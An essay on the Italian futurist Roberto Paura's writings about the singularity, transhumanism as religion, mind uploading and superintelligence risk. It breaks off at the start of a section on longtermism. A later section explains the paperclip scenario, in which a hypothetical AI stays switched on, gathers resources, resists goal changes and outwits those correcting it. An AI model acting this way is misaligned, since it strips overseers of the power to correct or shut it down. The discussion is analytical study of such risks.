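# Roberto Paura on superintelligence, the technological singularity and long-term AI futures

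## Who Roberto Paura is and how futures studies approaches the future

Roberto Paura is an Italian science journalist who heads the Italian Institute for the Future in Naples and writes about futures studies, the study of possible, probable and preferable futures. Since the mid-2010s, Paura has repeatedly written about predictions that machines will overtake human intelligence, that people will merge with machines, and that medicine or software will abolish death. Paura approaches these predictions as a student of culture rather than an engineer, asking where they come from, whose interests they serve and what they leave out.

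In iGuzzini's *All possible futures* (2023), an interview on a lighting manufacturer's website, Paura, born in 1986, describes studying international relations and nuclear physics, mentions a further degree in history, and denies being a political scientist or a physicist. Paura founded the Italian Institute for the Future in 2013. Edgeryders' *Italian Institute for the Future*, a short profile on a community platform, calls it the first Italian centre for futures studies. The institute holds a conference in Naples every year. The Millennium Project's *Futures Studies Conference 2025 in Italy* (2025), a notice from an international network of futurists, announced more than a hundred speakers, the theme "Closed Future / Open Futures" and a closing workshop on the newly formed Italian Institute for the Future Foundation. Paura is the foundation's president and appeared in that role on Radio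 Radicale's *Oggi Futuro* (2026) on 3 September 2026, in a broadcast about learning to live in "deep time" and escaping the trap of the present.

Paura also founded and edits *Futuri*, the journal of the Italian Institute for the Future. Some of its special issues come from a research group within the institute, the *Center for European Futures*, whose page carries a call for papers for an issue on Europe and the international system. Paura's essays for general readers appear in *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi*, an online cultural magazine. Some are long reviews, and readers need a little care to separate Paura's opinions from those of the author under review. Paura has published academic papers in journals of philosophy and of the social imagination.

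### How futures studies works

Paura distinguishes futures studies from the older futurology. Futurologists looked for the one future that was going to happen, and Paura told iGuzzini that believing in such a foreseeable future is naive. About fifty years ago the field widened to cover three kinds of future. A probable future is one that present trends make likely. A possible future is one that could happen, however unlikely. A preferable future is one that some group of people would choose, so it depends on values as much as evidence.

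Futurists use different tools for different kinds of future. For probable futures, they mostly use statistical methods, such as analysing long historical series. In a Delphi survey, researchers ask selected experts how likely an event is and how much it would matter, usually over several anonymous rounds so that the experts can revise their answers. In horizon scanning, futurists read widely to follow megatrends (large, slow changes such as the ageing of populations), catch weak signals (small early signs of something that may grow) and think about wild cards (improbable events with very large effects). They use the results to build scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of how the world might look at a later date.

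A port city planning for 2050 could use a forecast, which would give it one figure for container traffic, or a set of scenarios, which would describe several different futures for the city. Perhaps traffic has doubled in one, the sea has covered the docks in another, and residents have chosen to turn the quays into housing in a third. The council can then ask which of its present plans would make sense in all of these futures, and which one it wants to work towards. But it is hard to tell good scenario work from bad, because the futurist never promised that a scenario would happen, so nobody can mark it right or wrong in 2050.

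For Paura, the exercise has a civic purpose. The institute wants citizens, companies and public bodies to be able to change the future or soften its effects rather than merely endure it. Paura traces this aim to Alvin Toffler, the American futurist who wanted to open the debate about the future to everyone so that people would not suffer "future shock".

### The singularity and its vocabulary

The predictions Paura writes about look very different from a set of scenarios. The best known is the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and events can no longer be foreseen. Its main advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who set out the theory in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the introduction to the 2024 sequel, he defines the Singularity as a merger in which people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons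 in the cloud, gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He expects this around 2045. Kurzweil uses the word, which is borrowed from mathematics and the physics of black holes, as a metaphor for a change so radical that present-day minds cannot understand it. He does not mean that change will become infinitely fast.

The date rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By Kurzweil's figures, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when the sequel was written as in 2005, which is a doubling roughly every sixteen months. Kurzweil extrapolates this trend to predict its consequences.

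This is pure extrapolation, and it shows how extrapolating differs from imagining an alternative. Someone who accepts every point on Kurzweil's curve can still ask who will own the computers, whether most people want the merger, and what else a society could do with the same machines. Data on the price of computation cannot settle those questions. Paura does not reject the curve itself, and grants in the 2023 interview that the "typically exponential development" of technology lets futurists predict an enormous effect on society. Paura uses the term techno-optimists for people who believe that technology will in the long run solve all of humanity's problems. Paura disagrees with them and leans towards the opposing techno-realists, who distrust this rhetoric and point to the power that a few large technology companies have gathered.

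Several related terms recur in Paura's texts. Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. *Singularity believers and the new utopia of transhumanism* (Paura, 2016) explains that the movement's most radical hope is mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer, though some transhumanists would rather keep an improved body. (The same paper puts Kurzweil's singularity at about 2040, five years earlier than Kurzweil does.) A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It could arrive without people merging with machines, and some people who fear it have no connection with transhumanism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that protecting the very long-run future is a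 central moral priority.

### Hope, aspiration and the open future

Paura makes his fullest case against treating the future as an extension of the present in *Sperare o aspirare?* ("To hope or to aspire?"), a paper about theology. It appeared in Habdankaitė and Sisto's *The Future as a Problem* (2020), a special issue of the Turin philosophy journal *Trópos*. Paura starts by contrasting futurists, who assume that no ending is fixed, with Christian theology, in which history has one ending that God already knows, the Parousia, or second coming of Christ.

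A person may fail to know the future because human intelligence is limited or because there is not yet a single future to know, and Paura insists on keeping these reasons apart. Thomas Aquinas held that God sees every event as if it were present, while people can make fallible forecasts from experience. On this view, the future can already be settled even though people don't know it. Wendell Bell, who wrote a standard work on the foundations of futures studies, held instead that the future is open within certain limits. He relied on the French thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel's distinction between *facta*, past and present things that people can know, and *futura*, which nobody can know because they do not yet exist.

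Some theologians tried to reconcile God's foreknowledge with human free will. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina proposed that God knows what each person would freely do in any circumstances and chooses which circumstances to bring about. Paura gives the example of a walker who finds a fallen tree across the path. God arranged for the tree to be there, knowing that the walker would turn back instead of climbing over it and going on into a ravine. Molina would call the decision free because nothing stopped the walker from climbing over. Paura finds this solution contrived. Yet Eleonora Barbieri Masini, who taught social forecasting at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, saw Molina as a forerunner of her discipline because he allowed for many potential futures and held that human action helps decide which one becomes real. The more recent open theists go further and hold that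 even God does not know future free choices. Paura thinks their view leads to numerous contradictions.

Futures studies was popular until the end of the 1970s and then declined, which Paura blames mainly on the field's ambition to predict. Futurists could follow long trends well enough, but they could not foresee events that mattered more, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall or the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Italian sociologist Roberto Poli therefore proposed replacing forecasting with anticipation, which is qualitative, makes no predictions and focuses on breaks in trends. Anticipation includes what people imagine and aspire to, because both affect what they do now. Paura adds a political point from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who contrasts an ethics of possibility, concerned with the aspirations of less powerful groups, with an ethics of probability, the habit of counting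 and calculating that allows speculators to bet on disasters.

Bell and de Jouvenel already believed in an open future, so anticipation must have added something beyond openness. A futurist can believe in many possible futures and still hope to attach reliable probabilities to them, and it was that hope that failed.

According to Paura, the German Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann used the idea of anticipation in its modern sense before social scientists did. Moltmann noticed that the German word for future, *Zukunft*, covers two Latin words. *Futurum* is what grows out of things that already exist and can be extrapolated from them. *Adventus* is the arrival of something new, which people await and which changes how they act before it comes. Moltmann thought that extrapolation merely prolongs the present, and that this appeals only to those who "possess and dominate the present", while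 people who own nothing want a different future.

Paura concludes that futures studies and theology have converged, since both now treat the future as a horizon of hope that guides action today. This convergence is real but limited to the effect of hope on people in the present. Whether history has one ending is still disputed, and Paura sets that question aside in the conclusion. The Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose *The Principle of Hope* influenced both Moltmann and Poli, had objected that believers who are certain of the ending have no reason to work for it. Moltmann replied that hope for things unseen gives no security, and that it leaves believers protesting against misery and injustice until God keeps the promise. This may well answer the charge of idleness, but it still leaves believers with only one future.

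### The extended present

In *Finitudine ed escatologia nell'era del presente esteso*, an essay on three books published in 2020, Paura believes that society can no longer imagine a different future. This is a problem if people need to imagine one in order to act. Paura calls this condition the "extended present", a term from the sociologist Helga Nowotny. Time still moves forward, but the future only repeats the present, in the same cycle of days, weeks and years. Paura also draws on Barbara Adam, another sociologist of time, for the idea that institutions have "colonised" the future. Buildings, technologies, law, banks and insurance all serve to reduce risk and keep things as they are. A thirty-year mortgage, for example, commits lender and borrower to a distant year in which the house, the salary and the bank will all still exist.

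Much of the essay is about death. Paura writes that medieval Christians dreaded a sudden death because it could come before the sacraments and send the soul to hell, whereas most people today would choose to die in their sleep. He suggests a survey would probably show this modern preference, but doesn't cite one. With no afterlife to look forward to, people have only one life to fill. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that they respond by speeding it up, so that acceleration takes the place of the promise of eternal life.

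Paura then cautiously suggests that theologians stopped looking to a collective future before secular society did. The first Christians expected the kingdom of God to come soon and for everyone. When it did not come, their successors shifted the focus of eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, from the fate of the world to the fate of the individual soul, and hope became private. As an explanation of the extended present, this has a problem with dates, because the shift began in the first Christian centuries and the extended present belongs to recent decades. In between, medieval prophets of a new age and Enlightenment believers in progress still expected a collective future.

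Science has produced its own eschatologies, which connect the essay to Paura's work on technology. Paura reviews *Finitudine*, a philosophical novel by the philosopher of science Telmo Pievani, who examines several of them and rejects them all. Pievani argues that settling Mars would only postpone the end, because the Sun will eventually destroy that planet too and the universe itself will run down. People who hope to freeze bodies until medicine can cure death overlook the fact that evolution built mortality into every part of the organism, and progress can be reversed. Paura accepts most of this but predicts that myths of progress, space expansion and transhumanism will multiply, because human beings cannot stop hoping for a better future and for release from death. Paura's modest alternative is for each generation to work at changing the world, knowing that the effort may never end.

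A culture that keeps producing visions of immortality and life among the stars does not seem to have lost its future. The essay does not resolve this tension, but Paura's other texts suggest a possible reply. In *Sperare o aspirare?* Paura follows the sociologist Paolo Jedlowski in complaining that talk about the future has for decades assumed more capital and technology but an unchanged social and political order. In the 2023 interview Paura says that the visions of the big technology companies have become dominant and seek to "colonise the future". On this reading, the singularity would still belong to the extended present because it would change nearly everything except who is in charge.

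Paura develops these ideas, with varying degrees of belief in the technology itself, in five texts:

- 2016: *Singularity believers and the new utopia of transhumanism*, an academic paper on transhumanism as a technological religion.
- 2017: an essay on superintelligence as a danger.
- 2019: a second academic paper on the singularity and its likeness to religion.
- 2023: an essay on longtermism.
- 2025: an essay on generative AI, imagination and the replacement of people.

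## The singularity as a technological religion

Paura begins the 2016 paper with rich people who were paying for research into immortality. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, funded scientists studying ageing and said he preferred to fight death. The Russian billionaire Dmitry Itskov wrote to other very rich people in 2011 asking them to invest, and then founded the 2045 Initiative, which aims to achieve mind uploading by 2045. Paura thinks a faith motivates these investments. The paper presents transhumanism as a new utopia, and perhaps even a New Age-style religion, which mixes optimistic claims from research with the imagery of cyberculture.

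### End times with a date

Paura begins his comparison with Christianity by noting that Kurzweil had named a year for the singularity. Paura remarks that naming the year of an epochal change is typical of Christian messianism, especially among American evangelicals. By definition, nobody can describe what follows the singularity, and Paura likens this to the Gospel, where nobody can explain the resurrection or the New Jerusalem to people who live before the end. But most of his argument is about death. Some transhumanists hope to be frozen until medicine can revive them. To Paura this sounds very much like the Catholic prayer for those who "have fallen asleep in the hope of the resurrection".

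Belief in the singularity most closely resembles Christianity in its hope of overcoming death, though Christians expect to die before they rise and most transhumanists would rather not die at all. The predicted date is a weaker parallel, because Catholic doctrine holds that nobody knows when the end will come. In setting a date, Kurzweil resembles certain sects rather than Christianity in general. He also describes the world to come at length, including the microscopic robots he expects to repair people's cells.

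Paura takes much of the comparison from earlier critics. The Exeter philosopher Michael Hauskeller likened the transhumanists' future to the Land of Cockaigne, a medieval dreamland where food and drink rain from the sky and nobody dies, and called the singularity "the final utopia". But he also conceded that, thanks to the biosciences, "it actually seems possible that we will very soon achieve all this".

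Paura's idea that progress is a secular form of redemption, with futurists as its theologians, comes from Joel Dinerstein, a professor of cultural studies at Tulane University. Dinerstein also contrasted transhumanists, who redesign the human being and push society into the background, with older utopian writers, who redesigned society and left human beings much as they were. Dinerstein asked why the technologies, even if they work as promised, would produce a better society rather than "health, hedonism, and mobility for the upper classes". This question is the most useful thing Paura borrows, because it doesn't depend on any likeness to religion and would still need an answer if every forecast came true.

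Paura takes the comparison with Gnosticism from Erik Davis, who wrote *TechGnosis*. Gnosticism is a family of ancient beliefs in which matter imprisons the soul. Davis was writing about the extropians, a libertarian wing of transhumanism led by the philosopher Max More, and he recognised the Gnostic contempt for the body in their dream of moving into computers. The comparison fits people who want to upload their minds, but not those who would rather keep an improved body.

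The religious element is easiest to see in a smaller movement, the Turing Church, founded by Giulio Prisco, a physicist and former director of the World Transhumanist Association. Its members expect our distant descendants to become gods, reverse the slow death of the universe and bring back everyone who has ever lived. Paura traces this hope to the nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, who thought science would one day reassemble the scattered atoms of the dead. The physicist Richard Jones goes back further, to the medieval preacher Joachim of Fiore, who foretold a coming age of the Spirit on earth. According to Jones, transhumanists share the belief of Joachim's followers that history is bound to end this way.

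Figures in the Catholic Church see transhumanism as a competitor. Robert Gahl, an American theologian in Rome, called it "an anti-Christian concept", and Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi objected that it reduces the person to a body open to endless improvement. Paura says they are in conflict because both sides claim to know the truth about death and the fate of the universe. The anthropologist Abou Farman similarly argues that believers in the singularity answer questions about purpose that science has not addressed.

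### Floridi's two churches

In 2015 the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi divided the debate over artificial intelligence into two churches. "Singularitians" believe people can create a self-conscious machine, and "AItheists" believe they can't. According to Floridi, Singularitians want to ensure that the singularity either never happens or turns out well.

Paura objects that Floridi has grouped together people who want opposite things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to the transhumanist movement, which welcomes the singularity, while Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk feared a superintelligence and did not belong to the movement. Paura is right that fearing a machine is different from worshipping it, but Bostrom is the wrong example, and Floridi was right to group him with the other three. Paura's abstract names Bostrom beside Kurzweil and More among those who "preached" the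 singularity, yet Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had come out in 2014, is about how such a machine could destroy humanity. Three years after correcting Floridi, Paura (2019), in *A Rapture of the Nerds?*, presented Bostrom as a former transhumanist who had drawn back out of fear of existential risks, and quoted his complaint about "so much cheerleading of technology".

### What Italian transhumanists believed

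Most of the evidence in the 2016 paper comes from the writings of well-known figures, but Paura also cites a survey of the three main transhumanist groups in Italy, which Paura had published in *Futuri* in 2015. Of the respondents, 75% agreed strongly or fairly strongly that religions are the main obstacle to technical and scientific development. Yet 68% expected somebody to find a way to prevent biological death within their own lifetimes, a similar share were confident about mind uploading in the foreseeable future, and 59% supported freezing their own body or brain at death. Paura calls these beliefs "authentic dogmas of faith", and writes that most scientists are deeply sceptical of all of them and that believers draw their confidence from books by Kurzweil and other transhumanists.

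Paura gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentages are. If forty people answered, the gap between 68% and 59% amounts to three or four of them. The word "dogma" is also questionable, because nearly a third of the respondents did not share the belief about death. The figures don't show why the others held it or what would change their minds, which might help distinguish a faith from an over-optimistic forecast. Some people might even choose freezing because the alternative is burial, while expecting it to fail.

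International surveys have found more mixed beliefs about religion. Campa (2026), in *Transumanesimo e religioni*, used old polls of the World Transhumanist Association, an umbrella body for national groups, to reconstruct what its members believed. In 2007, 760 of the 3,737 members who received the questionnaire replied. About 64% were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular, while 31% described themselves as religious or spiritual, including Catholics, Protestants and Buddhists. About 1%, or roughly eight people, gave transhumanism itself as their religion. A manifesto on the Italian transhumanists' website, transumanisti.it, lists religion among the main subjects on which transhumanists disagree, in Italy and elsewhere. The hostility to religion in Paura's survey therefore can't be generalised to transhumanists as a whole.

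### Does the comparison count against the forecast?

Even if Paura's comparison is correct in every detail, it doesn't show that the singularity won't happen. People imagined winged angels long before they built aeroplanes, and that was no evidence against aeroplanes. An objection to the forecast has to concern machines, brains or trends. Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, cites one such objection from the scientist Vaclav Smil, who argues that every exponential curve eventually flattens or falls as it meets its limits, including limits on energy. Smil may be wrong about when that will happen to computing.

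The likeness to religion is at least a good reason to check Kurzweil's argument carefully, because people's confidence is poor evidence when they badly want something to be true. Kurzweil, whose age Paura gives as 67, would be about 92 in 2040, when he forecasts an end to death, so he could hope to benefit from it himself. Paura doesn't check the argument in the 2016 paper, beyond remarking that most scientists are sceptical.

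Mareš also reads the singularity as a myth about the end of the world, and says that this reading doesn't depend on whether the event will occur. He finds the same pattern in the warnings, where a superintelligence that exterminates humanity takes the place of the Last Judgement. This makes the comparison hard to use as a refutation, because it would discredit the fears about the singularity as well as the hopes.

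Max More claims the alchemists as "proto-transhumanists" but rejects the label of religion. He calls transhumanism a eupraxsophy, the philosopher Paul Kurtz's word for a non-religious philosophy of life that rejects faith and the supernatural, and adds that it aims to improve humanity and not only individuals. Paura answers with Dinerstein's remark about the upper classes, but Dinerstein published it seven years before More's text, and it has no bearing on whether transhumanists rely on faith. More's record gives his position some support, since Mareš notes that he and Bostrom were among eight contributors to a 2013 transhumanist anthology who questioned how fast an intelligence explosion could happen and how unpredictable its aftermath would be.

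Some of this disagreement is about the word "religion". If a religion needs a god or some other superhuman reality, More is right about most transhumanists. Sociologists who follow Émile Durkheim define religion by what it does for a group, so for them a movement with a community and shared symbols may qualify without a god. Campa, who explains both definitions, points out that the second would also cover the Cult of Reason of the French Revolution. Calling a movement a religion in such a broad sense hardly shows that its predictions are false.

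Campa draws on the association's founding documents to answer the usual picture of transhumanism. A 2003 FAQ described transhumanism as a family of evolving worldviews, open to correction, and warned that literally living for ever might prove impossible. Campa concludes that most early members wanted much longer lives and that only a minority pursued technological immortality. This is hard to reconcile with Paura's 68%, unless many of the Italians took an end to "biological death" to mean an end to ageing. Campa is also an insider. Beninati (2015) describes him as founder and honorary president of the Italian transhumanist association, and his claim about the minority rests partly on what he observed as a member.

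Eight years earlier, Campa (2018) had responded directly to Paura's paper in *Il culto della singolarità*, an article in the journal *Orbis Idearum*. He agrees with Paura that believers in the singularity start from scientific premises and stray into religion and metaphysics, but argues that they did so on purpose. Julian Huxley, the biologist who gave transhumanism its name, wrote in 1923 that a religion built on scientific thinking could achieve a stability and universality that no religion had yet reached. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* contains a dialogue in which Bill Gates finds Kurzweil's optimism close to religious faith. Kurzweil replies that people need a new religion, and when Gates asks whether it has a God, he answers, "Not yet, but there will be."

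This is better evidence than a resemblance, because it shows what Huxley and Kurzweil said they wanted. It also weakens More's reply in their case, but it doesn't cover everyone in Campa's history. The mathematician I. J. Good, reasoning from what an ultra-intelligent machine could do, predicted in the 1960s that it would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". John von Neumann, who was the first to speak of a singularity in this sense, thought that people might one day lose interest in science. Neither argument depends on a new religion, so the idea of the singularity doesn't have to depend on one either.

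### Could a copy be the person?

In the 2019 paper, Paura asks whether uploading could really give anyone eternal life, which comes much closer to testing the forecast. The main example is the physicist Frank Tipler, who assumes that human consciousness is information, so a computer could run it. In Tipler's account, intelligent life will spread through the universe, which will then contract to a final state called the Omega Point. Life will then control all matter, store unlimited information and be able to recreate the dead in a simulation, with simulated bodies and senses. The physics is doubtful because Tipler needs the universe to collapse, and Paura opens the paper with the prospect that it will instead run down for ever.

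Tipler argues that the recreated people would be the dead themselves, not just lookalikes. He relies on Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles, which holds that if x and y share every property, they are the same thing. On this view, if nobody can distinguish the copy from the original in any way, the copy is alive and is the original person, continuing after an interruption.

Leibniz's principle does not show that a perfect copy of a dead person is that person. Suppose the computer at the end of time runs two copies of the same person. Each matches the dead person equally well, but one could be in pain while the other was not, so they can't both be the same individual. Campa reports that transhumanists often raise this kind of objection to uploading among themselves, saying "That wouldn't be you". Tipler could answer that living people replace the matter in their bodies and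 remain themselves, so only the pattern counts. That may be right, but it is a separate theory of personal identity, and Leibniz's principle doesn't prove it.

Paura doubts that anyone could make a copy good enough to satisfy the principle, though he does not dispute the principle itself. A perfect copy would have to reason, feel empathy and share ethical values, and science has no agreed theory of how people and animals understand that others have minds. Paura gives the example of Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal. It responds to its name and acts pleased when a patient strokes it, and tests show that patients benefit, but it can never do anything unexpected. A cat that ignores its owner and licks its fur, by contrast, has a will of its own. For Paura, a machine with such a will would have intentions that its designers did not supply and would be able to hide them.

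One of Paura's reasons for doubt, given in 2019, is now out of date. Paura wrote that neural networks were effective only in routine, easily automated tasks, such as face recognition and translation, where the "brute force" of calculation matters more than intuition. Large language models are also neural networks, and they now hold long conversations, write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mareš used two of them, ChatGPT and Claude, for research and translation while writing on the singularity.

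This progress does much less to advance uploading, because engineers did not make these systems by copying a brain. The Human Brain Project tried to copy one, with a billion euros from the European Commission, but by Paura's account it was already certain to miss its 2023 goal. Fluent talk about feelings also doesn't show that a machine has any, so Paura's question about empathy is still open.

### Loading values that change

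A machine with its own intentions might turn against people. Paura reports that Bostrom's solution is to load humanity's shared values into the machine or, in the case of an emulation, to strengthen the mental states that correspond to them. But it is unclear how a programmer would express something like the desire for happiness in code, or which values the programmer should choose. People considered slavery normal until the nineteenth century, and much of the West shared racist beliefs for much of the twentieth. A machine loaded with the values of 1800 would have defended slavery forever. Future generations may likewise decide that it is wrong to prefer our own species to others. Paura infers that emulations would have to learn for themselves and choose their own values, which might be opposed to ours.

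The argument works well against giving a machine a fixed list of values, but letting it choose its own isn't the only alternative. Engineers could try to build a machine that keeps learning what people value and changes as they change. They would find it hard to decide whom the machine should follow when people disagree, and it would adopt people's new mistakes, but it would neither preserve the values of 1800 nor invent its own.

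Paura concludes that nobody gains immortality through emulation, whether or not the emulation can free itself from its programming. If it can't, it is a puppet that will go on imitating people after humanity is extinct, without being a person itself. If it can, it also escapes human control and becomes a new species, which is unlikely to want to merge with ours and may replace us.

The dilemma leaves out a faithful copy of a particular person, which is what the transhumanists want. Paura's own definitions, taken from a 2008 report by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, allow for one. A simulation reproduces only a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the causal workings inside it. Paro is a simulation. An emulation of a retired nurse would start with her memories, affections and bad temper, none of them written by a programmer. She would be a puppet only in the sense that everybody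 is, since nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that give them their first values. The engineers would not control her, but they did not control the living nurse either, and that did not make her alien to herself or hostile to humanity.

Whether the nurse survives is a separate question from whether it is safe to copy her. To survive, she needs to be independent of the programmers. Paura's worry about safety is reasonable, because emulations could work day and night and take most human jobs. Bostrom compares people in that situation to American horses, whose numbers fell from 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the 1950s after machines took over their work. He also considers the possibility that employers might keep emulations obedient by resetting them every evening so that they forgot the day. A nurse edited in that way might well be a puppet. So a society of emulations would have serious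 dangers, but Paura hasn't shown that a person could not survive as an emulation.

Paura at first argues cautiously that people should consider the possibility that nobody will ever achieve an emulation with autonomy and intentions, and not only for technical reasons. One non-technical reason is the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people recoil from artificial beings that resemble them too closely. This may be a reason not to build such copies, but it doesn't make them impossible. A page later, Paura writes that the emulations "would never be really alive, but only pale imitations". The paper contains no further argument for this stronger claim.

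The theological conclusion depends partly on that claim. Catholic theologians have disagreed about whether the Kingdom of God will transform this universe or replace it. Paura rejects the apparent alliance between transhumanists and those who expect transformation, whom Paura calls incarnationists, because in Catholic doctrine a person is body and soul together and must die before rising again, and because an upload would be inauthentic anyway. Paura is also wary of the opposing view, since Christians who think that earthly history has no bearing on the Kingdom may stop feeling responsible for it. Paura turns to Moltmann, who holds that people are right to resist evil and death through worldly utopias, but that these utopias need God's promise to complete them. Paura is kinder to transhumanists here than in the 2016 paper, because this view allows a Christian to share their refusal to accept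 death.

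## Superintelligence as a risk: from the paperclip scenario to longtermism

Paura's *In cerca del fantasma dentro la macchina* ("In search of the ghost inside the machine"), which appeared in October 2017 between the two academic papers, turns from emulations, which would at least start out as copies of people, to machines that do not resemble any person.

Paura starts from an idea in Pauwels and Bergier's controversial French book *The Morning of the Magicians* (1960), that inventors begin by imitating nature, although the resemblance is almost always useless to the invention. Science fiction writers spent decades on artificial people, from Asimov's robots to Philip K. Dick's androids, while most engineers gave up on the human shape and built software that nobody sees. By 2017, some of this software's behaviour was hard to follow. Paura mentions two Facebook chatbots that were meant to bargain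 over objects but drifted from English into a language of their own. Some people wondered whether the bots were plotting, and Paura calls this suspicion magical thinking because it attributes human intentions to "mere algorithms".

### The paperclip factory

Paura then takes seriously the idea of a machine that would destroy humanity. In 2003 Bostrom imagined an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, now known as the paperclip maximizer. Paura introduces it through *Universal Paperclips*, a deliberately plain computer game by Frank Lantz of New York University. The player starts with one paperclip machine, trades stocks to buy more, turns the whole Earth into paperclips, and finally fights alien probes that are also trying to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

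In Paura's retelling, an AI ordered to make paperclips puts that order above everything else, so it becomes exponentially more intelligent to find better methods. Once it is a superintelligence, it enslaves humanity and converts the planet to make more paperclips.

This short version of the paperclip scenario doesn't explain why a factory program would try to become more intelligent or why nobody would switch it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the missing steps. Some goals are useful for reaching almost any other goal. A machine that is off makes no paperclips, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to fear death. It also has a reason to acquire more metal and computing power, which would let it make more paperclips, and to resist if its owner decides to make staples instead. If it can also redesign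 itself and start the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, it may be able to outwit anyone who tries to correct it by the time the owner notices that the order was badly worded. The redesign is the most doubtful step, since a program could have good reason to become more intelligent but no means of doing it.

Paura also considers the objection that a machine which turned the Earth into paperclips would not be intelligent, because an intelligent one would see the harm. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, expressed a similar view in 2024 when she said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Paura replies that the objection works only if we assume the machine thinks like us. Other kinds of intelligence will probably have other goals and values, so Bostrom's scenario "seems plausible". In a similar scenario,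 an AI built to solve problems in theoretical physics might turn the planet into a giant particle accelerator to test its theories.

Paura is right that an agent can recognize a harm without caring about it. A cigarette manufacturer can know exactly what smoking does to the lungs and still sell cigarettes. Philosophers call the general principle, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, orthogonality. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, general intelligence in one premise and skill at reaching given goals in the other. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that the second sense is enough for both premises, because a machine that is skilled enough at reaching its goals can be dangerous without being wise.

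But Paura also claims more in his reply than he needs to. The paperclip machine's goal isn't alien, since it came from whoever runs the factory. The machine would be just as dangerous if it understood people perfectly and followed the order anyway. Orthogonality means only that strange goals are possible, but Paura makes a prediction when he writes that "everything" suggests other intelligences will have values different from ours. He leaves out that engineers have some influence over what a machine learns to value. They may well fail, for the reasons discussed under value loading, but the outcome isn't settled.

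Paura concludes that the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person, may become useless. He suggests it might make more sense to develop protocols like those of SETI, the search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, and to scan the depths of the Web for alien minds pursuing their own projects. The suggestion's one real merit is that it allows for machine intelligence that doesn't look human. Otherwise the two situations are very different, because astronomers can study only the signals that reach them, while engineers can run the machine itself a thousand times with slightly different instructions and record what happens inside, even if they struggle to interpret the record.

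### Does the machine have to feel anything?

Paura describes the AI in the paperclip factory as "vaguely sentient" and asks what will happen when AIs become sentient and far surpass us. Sentience is an odd detail in an essay that gives the machine neither a human body nor human values. The argument doesn't depend on it, because the machine needs only a goal and the ability to pursue it.

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that consciousness would not by itself make an AI more dangerous. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and consciousness as subjective experience. If a present-day AI became conscious without becoming more capable, its powers would be as limited as before and it would pose no new threat to humanity. VanRullen also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines an analyst who finds that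 a program will destroy humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the prediction.

VanRullen allows two indirect connections between consciousness and the risk from AI, one that would reduce the danger and one that would accompany it. Consciousness may be necessary for empathy, so a conscious AI might be less inclined to hurt people. The computations that produce consciousness may also be necessary for very high intelligence, in which case any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be conscious. Nobody knows whether either is true. VanRullen's comparison of current systems with cockroaches and mice already looks strange now that AI solves famous mathematical problems, but his argument doesn't depend on that comparison.

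In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, as Paura did. One author expected AI to develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. This matters because people waiting for signs of feeling could overlook a dangerous machine that has no feelings.

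### Pinna's doubts

On the same day as the essay, the magazine published *Come è difficile sognare topolini elettrici* ("How hard it is to dream of electric mice"), Paura's interview with the sceptic Lorenzo Pinna. Pinna is a science writer who worked for many years on the Italian television programme *Superquark*. When Paura asked him to choose between Floridi's two camps, he said that the real singularity had already happened, between the middle of the nineteenth century and the First World War, when scientists and inventors produced electromagnetic theory, the telephone, the aeroplane and much else.

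Pinna did not expect machines to match human intelligence within the 20 or 50 years that enthusiasts predicted, if only because nobody yet understood how human intelligence works. He had once filmed the Blue Brain project, where researchers were simulating about 10,000 mouse brain neurons. The simulation needed an IBM supercomputer that used megawatts of power, enough for a small town, while Pinna said a whole human brain runs on 40 watts.

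Pinna saw no need to start planning the defence against superintelligence that Bostrom recommended. He worried about the "weak" AI already in use in search engines, translation software and driverless cars. Such systems can find patterns that aren't there, and he thought this especially dangerous if people relied on the systems for military or geopolitical strategy without careful supervision.

His warning about weak AI has held up better than his reason for doubting strong AI. The comparison of watts shows that simulating a brain takes a lot of power, which matters only if machines have to become intelligent by simulating brains. Pauwels and Bergier's remark about useless likeness, at the start of Paura's essay, is a good reason to think they don't. Pinna himself explained in the interview that machine-learning programs extract knowledge from huge quantities of data, and engineers have made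 a lot of progress with that method without first understanding the brain.

### Musk and the long term

By April 2023 the fear of superintelligence had gained powerful backers, and Paura turned his attention from the machine to them. In *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo* ("The problem with Elon Musk and with longtermism"), he reviewed a critical book on Musk by the journalist Fabio Chiusi.

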